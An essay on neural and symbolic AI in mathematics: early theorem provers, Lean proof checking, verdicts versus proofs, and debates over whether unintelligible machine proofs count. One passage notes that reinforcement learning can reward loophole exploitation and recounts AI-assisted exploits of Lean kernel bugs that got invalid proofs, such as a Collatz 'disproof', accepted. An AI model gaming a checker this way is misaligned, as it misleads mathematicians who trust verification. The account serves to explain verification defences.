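# Neural networks, symbolic AI and mathematical proof

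## Neural networks, symbolic systems and what a proof is

Artificial intelligence has two main traditions, and both have produced programs that do mathematics. A symbolic system is a program that applies explicit rules to discrete expressions, such as formulas. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical connection strengths, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines the two. Researchers disagree about whether a neural network can reason mathematically by itself or needs a symbolic system. They also disagree about how much credit a program deserves for a correct answer without a proof.

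Jeremy Avigad is a logician at Carnegie Mellon University who works on symbolic methods. His *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) takes its description of two traditions in AI from Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of neural networks. The logic-inspired tradition treats step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence, so programmers write rules of inference by hand and the machine applies them to symbolic expressions. The brain-inspired tradition puts learning first. Its programmers design a rule for changing connection strengths, and the network forms its own representations from data.

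By the early 1940s, when engineers were building the first digital computers, logicians already had axioms for mathematics, procedures for finding proofs, and theorems about the limits of such procedures. According to Avigad, most researchers for the rest of the century treated reasoning, grammar and even vision as the manipulation of symbols. The field shifted towards machine learning with a series of publicised successes, including AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Avigad admits that this change felt like a threat to symbolic researchers, and the essay is partly a defence of their work.

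### A symbolic system at work

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented Logic Theorist in 1956, and many historians call it the first AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the three volumes in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms by fixed rules. One such rule allows anyone who has "A" and "if A then B" to write down "B". The rule depends only on the shape of the formulas, so a machine can apply it without any information about what A means.

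Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* (Pantsar, 2024) repeats the account that Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85 was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Newell and Simon sent that proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it because the system of *Principia* was out of date.

Other symbolic programs soon did better. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote one for an IBM 704 computer that proved more than 200 *Principia* theorems in under three minutes, not counting the time for reading in and printing out. Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) includes its proof of theorem 2.45, on which Logic Theorist had spent 12 minutes and Wang's program about three seconds. The theorem is that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. In slightly simplified notation the proof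 runs:

```
not (P or Q)  →  not P
              →  not P, (P or Q)
P             →  (P or Q)
P             →  P, Q
```

A line holds if something to the left of the arrow is false or something to the right is true. At each step the program finds the leftmost "not", "or" or similar word and removes it by the rule for that word. The rule for "not" removes the word and moves its formula across the arrow, which produces the second and third lines. An "or" on the right becomes a comma. In the last line P is on both sides, so the line holds whatever P and Q mean. Each line above it follows from the one below.

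Logicians already had a quicker way to settle such formulas. A truth table tries every combination of true and false for the letters and shows whether the formula always comes out true. Newell, Shaw and Simon chose not to use it because it gives no proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. They wanted more than a verdict, meaning a "true" or "false" answer or any other result given without a proof. Symbolic AI researchers were therefore dealing with the difference between verdicts and proofs decades before neural networks were any good at mathematics.

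### Networks and language models

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, adds the products, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the network gives good answers, often on examples that were not used in training. No programmer has written down the rule it follows, and nobody can easily work out a rule from the trained connection strengths.

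A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Current AI assistants are language models with further training. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. These steps become part of the text the model is continuing, so later steps can use earlier ones.

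Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a reward. In mathematics, developers can reward a correct final answer or a proof that a checking program accepts. Rewarding only final answers does not directly train a model to produce sound arguments.

### The sum of two odd numbers

A small theorem is enough to show the difference between a verdict and a proof: the sum of two odd numbers is even.

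Suppose a researcher trains a network on thousands of short mathematical statements labelled "true" or "false", and then enters this one. The network might correctly output "true" with a probability of 0.98 (an invented figure). Even if that probability is well calibrated, so that 98 out of every 100 statements with that score are true, a user cannot tell which two are false and has no argument to inspect. Testing more pairs of numbers would not prove the theorem either, because it covers infinitely many pairs.

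An informal proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and expert readers check it. Here it takes a few lines. An odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so write the two numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1. Then

(2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2j + 2k + 2 = 2(j + k + 1).

The sum is twice the whole number j + k + 1, so it is even. Since j and k can be any whole numbers, the argument covers every pair at once.

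Even this proof reorders and regroups the terms without naming the laws that allow it. That is acceptable in a short proof, but in a long paper a skipped step can hide a mistake. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof software Lean, gives an example in the lecture *Lean* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao was translating one of his published arguments into Lean when the software failed to complete a step. The step needed a number n to be greater than 3, but Tao had only assumed that it was greater than 2.

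A formal proof closes such gaps because it is written in a fixed formal language and every step follows a stated rule. Translating an informal statement or proof into such a language is called formalisation. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step obeys the rules. Lean is the formal language and proof checker most used in current AI mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013. Lean's users have built a shared library, Mathlib, which de Moura put at more than 200,000 theorems in March 2026.

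The theorem about odd numbers is one of them. This is the proof from LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*, with the letters changed to match the informal version:

```lean
lemma Odd.add_odd : Odd m → Odd n → Even (m + n) := by
  rintro ⟨j, rfl⟩ ⟨k, rfl⟩
  refine ⟨j + k + 1, ?_⟩
  rw [two_mul, two_mul]
  ac_rfl
```

- `lemma` gives the theorem a name and states it: if m is odd and n is odd, then m + n is even. The word `by` opens the proof.
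- `rintro` unpacks the two assumptions. In Mathlib a number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k. The line names the two hidden numbers j and k, and puts 2j + 1 and 2k + 1 in place of m and n.
- `refine` supplies the key number. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r, so the author has to produce an r. The line offers j + k + 1. The `?_` marks what remains to be shown, namely that (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) equals (j + k + 1) + (j + k + 1).
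- `rw` rewrites 2j as j + j and 2k as k + k, using a library theorem called `two_mul`.
- `ac_rfl` finishes the proof. Each side now contains two j's, two k's and two 1's, and the command matches them up by reordering and regrouping.

The only idea in the proof is the choice of j + k + 1, and the rest is routine. With j + k instead, the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have reported an error. In a smaller example from de Moura's lecture, one proves that 3 is odd by supplying the number 1, because 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If one supplies 2, Lean rejects the proof.

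### Trusting a small checker

Commands such as `ac_rfl` are called tactics. They are programs, some of them large, and they can contain bugs. Lean's design allows for this. *The Lean Language Reference*, the manual from Lean's nonprofit developer, Lean FRO, explains that every tactic has to output a full proof in a simple core language. A small component called the kernel then checks that proof. The kernel has no part in finding proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having only the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them.

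The kernel therefore checks every proof the same way, whether it came from a professor or is a language model's hundredth guess. An unreliable network can still contribute reliable mathematics because the kernel rejects its wrong attempts, though they use computing time.

The kernel is also simple enough for other people to write their own. Lean FRO (2026) hosts several independent versions in different programming languages. When one version accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one has a bug, and the developers can use that proof to look for it.

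How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to trick the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This caution makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a proof accepted, including exploiting a loophole. For everyday work by honest authors, the tick marks in Lean's editor are enough. A stricter check lists every assumption behind a theorem, which exposes any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. For high-stakes cases, the user can write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file and use a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves that exact statement.

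These defences failed in July 2026. First Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, though Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that comparator still caught such proofs. Days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem that asks whether a simple recipe (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1) always leads to 1. The disproof was invalid and relied on another kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that comparator did not protect against this one. An independent checker, nanoda, had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit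 both. Lean FRO now plans to make independent checking the default practice. A small checker is good grounds for confidence, especially when several agree, but it can still have bugs.

Even a perfect kernel could not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. An introduction to Lean from ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, uses the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone who wanted to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, but typed `Even` for `Odd` in the assumptions, could prove the ZIB theorem instead. Lean would accept the proof because it is correct, but the intended theorem would remain unproved. A reader can easily spot this slip, but research-level statements rest on long chains of definitions, where a slip is much harder to see. De Moura thinks that reading the formal statement and confirming its meaning remains a job for people.

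A checker also does not show which theorems are worth proving. Wang's second program generated about 14,000 logical formulas in an hour and kept about 1,000 theorems as non-trivial. Wang called the result disappointing because too many of those theorems were trivial.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about neural networks and mathematics often conflate three questions. One is whether neural networks can produce proofs at all. Experiments can answer this, and in 2025 and 2026 AI systems produced proofs that solved several long-standing open problems.

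Another question is whether neural networks need symbolic parts to prove theorems. A proof in Lean does not settle this, because Lean is itself a symbolic program and has checked the proof. The answer depends on whether Lean guided the search, supplied rewards during training, or only checked the finished proof. Hinton holds that networks do not need symbolic parts. Avigad reported in early 2025 that many researchers expected the most from combining neural and symbolic methods.

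Experiments can show how often a network's verdicts are right, but whether a right verdict without a proof is a mark of intelligence depends on what one means by intelligence. Pantsar points to a standard distinction between intelligence as a property of behaviour and as a property of the processes inside. Simon later claimed that Logic Theorist had explained how a material system could have the properties of mind. Pantsar, by contrast, thinks that modern rule-based provers, which achieve far more than Logic Theorist did, are not intelligent in any way. If that is correct, a program can produce perfect proofs without being intelligent, and the lack of a proof may not be strong evidence that a network is not intelligent.

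## Is a system intelligent if it is right but gives no proof?

In a 1999 essay, the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any precisely stated mathematical claim. It is always right but never gives a reason. Enayat (2026) returns to Rav's essay in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Theorems about computation rule out such a machine for mathematics as a whole, but it is a clear example of a system that is right without giving proofs.

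The opposite machine is a rule-based prover like those of the 1950s, but with unlimited time. For every theorem it reaches, it prints a complete derivation that a proof checker would accept. But as Pantsar observes, such a program could list a million theorems, of which mathematicians would probably find only a few interesting.

Whether either machine is intelligent is a separate question from whether anybody gains knowledge or understanding from it. Intelligence is an ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. Since Plato, most philosophers have held that knowledge of a fact requires more than a true belief, because a lucky guess can also be true. Understanding requires more than knowledge. The chapter *Mathematical understanding* argues that a theory of it should be a theory of abilities to think and reason mathematically. For instance, someone who understands why two odd numbers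 have an even sum can quickly work out whether three odd numbers have an odd or even sum. PYTHIAGORA's users could learn a great many facts without gaining any such ability. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher made a similar prediction about AI in general in 2023, writing that complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding" (quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026).

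### Patterns that fail

Mathematicians distrust verdicts without proofs because a pattern in numbers can hold for a long time and then fail. Take the formula n² + n + 41. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 it gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide them. The values stay prime up to n = 39, which gives 1601. At n = 40 the pattern breaks:

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681.

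A short proof explains why n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 and why the run ends at n = 40, which could not be inferred from the forty primes alone. Whether a prime p divides n² + n + 41 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p, so a finite check covers every n and shows that none of the twelve primes below 41 ever divides a value of the formula. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the smallest value that could be composite is 41², or 1681. The formula stays below 1681 until n = 40, where it equals 1681.

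A pattern in the number of primes lasts far longer. Mathematicians write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. Near a large number t, roughly one number in every ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t over the whole range therefore gives an estimate of π(x). The exact version of this estimate is the logarithmic integral, li(x). It is very accurate, but it always seems to come out slightly too high:

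| x | π(x) | li(x), rounded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 178 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 |

Calculations have shown that π(x) is smaller than li(x) for every x from 2 to about 10¹⁹. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The lowest region where mathematicians have shown this to happen is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

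The explanation comes from Bernhard Riemann's work on primes, in which li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes, with smaller contributions from cubes and higher powers. It should therefore exceed π(x) by about half the number of primes up to √x. When x is a trillion, √x is a million. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so the predicted gap is 39,249, close to the actual gap of 38,263. But Riemann's formula also contains an infinite sum of waves that push π(x) above and below this average. Littlewood showed that the largest swings outgrow the average gap by a factor of about ln ln ln x, which grows without limit but extremely slowly, from 1.3 at 10¹⁹ to 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Eventually enough waves line up to eliminate the gap.

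A network trained on every computed case would never have seen a reversal, and it could assign high confidence to a false generalisation. PYTHIAGORA would not make this mistake, since by definition it is always right. A real network has no such guarantee, so its users have to infer from its past successes that it will be right about the next case. The example of the primes shows that this inference can be badly wrong.

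Mathematicians still sensibly rely on evidence short of proof. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* describes how they use hunches and plausibility to choose problems and award grants. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes that most mathematicians believed for good reasons without a proof. The AI-assisted proof of November 2026 confirmed that they were right.

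### Knowledge from a reliable source

PYTHIAGORA's perfect record might be enough to give its users knowledge. Reliabilist philosophers, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, hold that a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even when the believer has no reasons to offer. For example, most people know what they had for breakfast, though few could explain why their memory deserves trust.

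Srinivasa Ramanujan is the obvious example in mathematics. In January 1913, when he was a clerk in Madras with little formal training, he sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge more than a hundred formulas with almost no proofs. Hardy recognised some, proved others with difficulty, and concluded that the strangest ones must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Mathematicians later worked through more than 3,000 results in Ramanujan's notebooks and found few errors. If being reliably right is enough for knowledge, Ramanujan knew most of these formulas long before anyone published a proof.

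Ramanujan is not a clear example of someone who was right without having reasons. He worked on a slate and copied only the results onto paper, so he may have had arguments that he never recorded. He was also more reliable in some subjects than in others. He claimed that his formula for the number of primes was far more accurate than any such formula can be, and Hardy later explained that his theory of primes in effect left out the oscillating terms. Someone who had judged him only by his other formulas would have wrongly trusted his work on primes.

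Critics of reliabilism insist that somebody must first establish that a source is dependable. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these beliefs, and Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature. A reliabilist can reply that Truetemp does know it but does not know that he knows. This reply does little to help a mathematician who wants to build on a machine's answer, because the mathematician still has to decide how far to trust the machine.

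If a machine outputs only that a statement is a theorem, its answer is hard to check, because checking it means constructing a proof. Pantsar concludes that such an answer gives users very little information. If the machine outputs a full derivation, a proof checker can check it directly.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove in advance how reliable a verdict will be. One standard test of whether a large number is prime makes random choices and checks each one for evidence that the number is not prime. If the number is not prime, each choice has at least a three-in-four chance of revealing this, so the chance that 50 independent choices all fail to do so is at most 1 in 4⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Even so, Fallis (2004), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, reports that mathematicians will not use probabilistic proofs to establish that a claim is true, though he quotes David Harel's remark that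 very probable answers are fine for matters such as "wealth, health, and survival".

Doron Zeilberger expected this attitude to change. In 1993 he predicted papers announcing that the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion (Aberdein 2018, *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*). Even a proof would not give complete certainty, because a proof does not display its own correctness and people make mistakes when they check one, as De Toffoli (2024) points out in *Proofs for a Price*. The advantage of a proof is that a doubtful reader can look for the faulty step.

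None of this makes PYTHIAGORA intelligent. A good thermometer gives people knowledge of the temperature, but nobody calls it intelligent. Reliabilism is a theory of when a belief counts as knowledge, so at most it shows that a source can be useful without giving reasons.

### Proofs without judgement

The rule-based prover gives reasons in the sense that it prints a derivation for everything. Herbert Simon claimed that Logic Theorist explained how matter can have a mind. Pantsar traces this claim to early AI researchers' shared assumption that there is no important difference between a program that behaves like a thinking person and one that thinks like a person.

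Hao Wang's work is a good reason to distinguish proving theorems from having a mind. His program used a purely mechanical routine and outdid Simon's Logic Theorist on the theorems of *Principia Mathematica*. If proving such theorems were enough for a mind, Wang's program would have more of a mind than Logic Theorist. It seems more reasonable to conclude that these theorems require less intelligence than people had assumed.

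The philosopher Ned Block gave a more general argument in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table written beforehand by its programmers. It would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence would be the programmers'. Similarly, in mathematics, a table with "true" or "false" beside each of a billion statements would pass for PYTHIAGORA as long as nobody asked about a statement outside the table, and a table of stored proofs would pass for a prover.

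However, no table could cover every statement in advance, so the argument has limited force against real systems. When a system solves problems unlike any its makers gave it, it is probably not looking up the answers. Its behaviour is then good evidence about how it works inside, although it does not show the exact process.

One of Pantsar's two reasons for denying that rule-based provers are intelligent is that their processing does not concern what a theorem is about. This is true, and it is also why people trust these provers. A person who follows a prover's rules on paper can ignore the meaning too, and is still intelligent. But the person can return to the meaning when it matters, for example to notice that a formal statement does not mean what its author intended.

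The other reason is that provers cannot distinguish interesting results from trivial ones. Programmers have tried to give them rules for this, mostly by having them look for short proofs, but even simplicity is hard to define. One can count the lines of a proof or the symbols in each line, or measure how tangled the connections between lines are, but there is no obvious way to combine these measures. A more principled measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of twenty b's has a lower complexity than a random-looking string of the same length because a shorter program can print it. But no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Interest is even harder to define because it depends on history. Pantsar's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose importance comes partly from the centuries mathematicians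 spent on it.

An intelligent system probably need not share human judgements of what is interesting. Pantsar allows that a neural network might follow "its own rationality" and find different theorems interesting. Producing trivial results is not a clear sign of stupidity either. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) argues, within an abstract model of learning, that a system must generate trivia to generate valuable mathematics. Human mathematicians also produce many results they throw away, but they have some ability to sort their results afterwards, which the 1950s provers lacked.

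Pantsar deliberately leaves "intelligent" undefined, so the argument does not fully support the verdict that provers "are not intelligent in any way". It does show that people normally expect more of a good mathematician than valid proofs. Pantsar expects insight and beauty to be too vague for explicit rules, and suggests that a neural network could learn to recognise them from examples. If so, an important part of mathematical judgement may be pattern recognition, which would be awkward for anyone who thinks that symbolic rules are the intelligent part of mathematics.

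### The four-colour theorem

In the 1970s a computer proof turned these questions into a practical dispute. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) reports that they reduced the theorem to 1,834 configurations and used a computer program to check each one.

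The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours had not used. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if it leads to this kind of contradiction. To finish the proof, they need a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one.

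In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof with a very short list of arrangements, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that the argument failed for countries with five neighbours. Appel and Haken had to replace that one case with a large collection of more complicated arrangements. Aberdein notes that other mathematicians cut the list to 633 in 1994, and that checking even those requires a computer.

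The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the nature of mathematics. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) sets out his argument. Mathematicians find a traditional proof convincing, and they can survey and formalise it. Tymoczko accepted that the four-colour proof was convincing and formalisable, but no person could survey it, since checking the calculations by hand would take longer than a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore had to rely on a machine, which they trusted because of facts about its hardware and programming. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first in mathematics known partly by experiment.

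Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that included one extraordinary genius, Simon, who proves many results but announces others without proof. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a form of proof. Aberdein explains that Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, because both are appeals to authority, but that people can have good grounds for trusting the computer. Yuri Manin, in *Foundations as Superstructure* (2012), rejects authority altogether as a basis for accepting mathematics. For Manin, a proof ideally establishes that a statement is true through elementary steps that follow rules set in advance.

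Tymoczko's critics mostly denied that computers had introduced anything new. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student may be unable to follow a difficult argument by a good mathematician, but that does not make the argument a different kind of proof. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people's knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel noticed that people in his audiences who were over forty could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

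Teller's distinction seems right, and it helps with AI too. An argument's validity does not depend on who can follow it. But Tymoczko was also right that people's grounds for accepting the theorem had changed, and better checking has since improved them. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed writing a program and proving that if it answers "yes", the theorem is true. A proof checker could then check the proof about the program. The formalisation that mathematicians completed in 2005 in the proof checker Coq worked in much this way. A one-word verdict can therefore establish truth as well as a proof can, provided that somebody has proved that the machine giving it is correct.

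Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, adds that formal proofs can be readable. Some are surveyable, and certain formal languages are designed partly to make proofs legible. The four-colour theorem, however, still has no proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough. Cook reports that everybody is satisfied that the theorem is true, but nobody has found a satisfying proof. Edward Swart defended the existing proof as no less explanatory than any other proof that works through a list of cases. He may be right, but that would show only that such proofs often leave people without an explanation.

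### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

The same complaint arose on a larger scale in late 2026, when a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, published in December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede treat this as a reason to reconsider what a proof is. They want proofs to be shareable and intelligible, and to give people insight. They argue that through most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A traditional proof also lets readers check the result for themselves. Formalisation breaks this connection between proof and understanding, because a machine can check a formal proof that no person understands.

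Tanswell and Berg (2025) take the stricter position that proofs from language models can never give properly mathematical justification, even after a computer or a person has checked them. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary refereeing because, as Pantsar notes, referees assess the mathematics in a paper, not the mental processes that produced it. If an expert follows every step of a language model's proof and finds them all correct, it is hard to see what further justification a human author would have supplied.

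In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, responds to a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration held that AI companies' goals conflict with those of mathematicians. Nguyen argues that standards of proof have always changed, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and eventually computer-assisted proofs. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, was already too long for any one person to absorb fully. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not studied. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to extract that understanding from an AI's output.

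This history is a strong argument against requiring that one person understand a whole proof for it to count as a proof, but a weaker one against De Toffoli and Duede's worry about a proof that nobody understands at all. In the classification of finite simple groups, different specialists understood different parts, and together they could explain most of it. If no specialist understands any part of a machine's proof, people have not yet begun to divide the work of understanding it.

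The older formal definition of proof, which Nesterov (2026) traces to David Hilbert in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, does not require understanding. It defines a proof as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". By this definition, a correct Lean proof counts even if nobody has read it. Nesterov calls it a convenient lie that mathematicians work to this standard, since nobody submits papers in Hilbert's format. He compares this definition of proof with the formal definition of a computable function. The formal definition prevailed in software, where people accept a neural network that plays chess as a program, although nobody can explain the insight it uses to win.

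Many philosophers connect the formal and informal standards by saying that an informal proof is correct if mathematicians could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call this the Standard View. They argue that it misses what makes proofs valuable, since formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for that value. Kempe's mistaken proof illustrates why it might not be necessary. It introduced reducibility and the idea of a list of configurations, at least one of which must appear in every map, and Appel and Haken built their proof on both.

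Rav invented PYTHIAGORA for a similar reason. Proofs contain methods and concepts that mathematicians reuse elsewhere, so a machine that made proofs unnecessary for establishing truth would remove a main source of new mathematics. Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which would be pointless if truth were all they wanted.

Early in his career, the Fields Medal-winning geometer William Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His proofs were highly technical and did little to teach other people his methods. Researchers left the field because they expected him to solve all the important problems before they could catch up. Thurston learned from this experience and later concentrated on results that helped others learn his methods, and a community grew around them. His early theorems were equally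 true but did less for mathematics.

The mathematician David Bessis goes further and denies that proving is always the hard part. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes one of his own best theorems, which was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove once the groundwork was in place. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the right definitions. Bessis distinguishes "official math", in which theorems follow mechanically from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions that people use to create and understand it. Neither PYTHIAGORA nor the rule-based prover does secret math, since PYTHIAGORA only responds to questions people give it and the prover has no way to choose one.

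### What argument can settle

This dispute is partly about words. Weatherall and Wolfson cite John Burgess and De Toffoli for the view that many disputes over the Standard View are merely terminological, and the same is true of some disputes about AI. Machines produce proofs that nobody understands if "proof" means what Hilbert meant, but not if it means what De Toffoli and Duede want it to mean, even though the facts about the machine are the same either way.

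A proof should not be required for every sign of intelligence, because that would exclude most of the judgement that goes into choosing problems and forming conjectures. Valid proofs are also not sufficient for intelligence, since Wang's 1958 program would then count as intelligent. A network that gives correct answers without proofs may therefore be intelligent, but mathematicians want more from mathematics than correct answers.

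Whether actual networks resemble either imaginary machine is an empirical matter. Whether automated provers can have new ideas depends on what they produce, so no definition of proof could establish Weatherall and Wolfson's passing remark that they cannot. Whether a system understands a proof is also an empirical matter, if understanding is a set of abilities. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, propose that a person understands a proof by rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. In the proof about odd numbers, the plan is to find a whole number that is half of the sum. A researcher could test whether a system has the plan by asking for the same result about three numbers, or by removing a key assumption and checking whether the system identifies which step fails.

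Enayat thinks PYTHIAGORA already looks technologically modest. Current AI systems can suggest intermediate results, translate informal arguments into formal ones and offer several explanations of the same theorem, so they do not fit neatly on either side of Rav's contrast. Such a system might reach its answer by following the proof it prints, or it might reach it some other way and write the proof afterwards. The printed text could be the same in both cases, and only experiments on the system could distinguish the two.

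## Hinton's case against hybrids and the replies

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that a neural network can handle all of mathematical reasoning, including the careful steps usually associated with logic. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has argued with supporters of symbolic AI since he was a graduate student. Two of his critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Vaishak Belle, think that reliable reasoning needs a hybrid. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mean different things by "hybrid".

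### What Hinton has said

When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh in 1972, nearly everyone there worked on symbolic AI. In a June 2024 interview with Vassilis Galanos, he recalls other students telling him that networks would never be intelligent because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure interrupts itself to run another copy of itself. By 1973 he had built a network that could. It drew capital letters, and it drew an I by drawing a T and then adding a stroke across the bottom. The network therefore had to pause the I, draw the T with the same units and connections, and then return to the I. A short-term memory linked each state of the network to a number for how deep in the task it was. After the T, the program reduced this number by one, and the memory restored the earlier state.

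Hinton's colleagues could not see why anyone would want a network to do recursion when an ordinary programming language did it easily. He also had to specify what every group of units should do at every moment, so the experiment showed that a network can carry out a recursive procedure, but not that it can learn one.

On the podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton told Tom Mitchell about his best-known example from the 1980s of a neural network that learns. He turned facts from family trees into triples of symbols (a person, a relationship and another person) and trained a network to predict the third symbol from the first two. The network learned its own features for each person, such as their generation and their branch of the family. Its inputs and outputs were symbols, but it used patterns of activity to get from one to the other.

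Hinton was not hostile to symbols at this stage. In 1990 he edited a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on "connectionist symbol processing" (connectionism is the study of the mind using neural networks). His own paper in it, *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks*, describes two ways for a network to reach a conclusion. In an intuitive inference, the units influence one another until their activity settles into a stable pattern, which is the answer. In a rational inference, which is more deliberate, the network makes a sequence of intuitive inferences and changes which part of the problem its units represent between them.

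By 2018 Hinton's tone was harsher. *On the relevance of logic for AI*, by Belle, reports that he compared a fixation on symbols to funding research on petrol engines, though its source is another person's tweet. Hinton gave a fuller version that year in Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*. He imagined petrol-engine makers who admit that electric motors work well, then propose a hybrid that uses one to inject petrol into the engine. He thought supporters of symbolic AI wanted to make deep learning (learning in networks with many layers) subordinate to symbolic reasoning in the same way.

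In 2020 Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", but added that this would take more conceptual breakthroughs, especially in getting large patterns of neural activity to carry out reasoning. In 2023 he told the same magazine that crows solve puzzles without language, by changing the connections between their neurons, so "it has to be possible to learn complicated things" by changing the connections in an artificial network.

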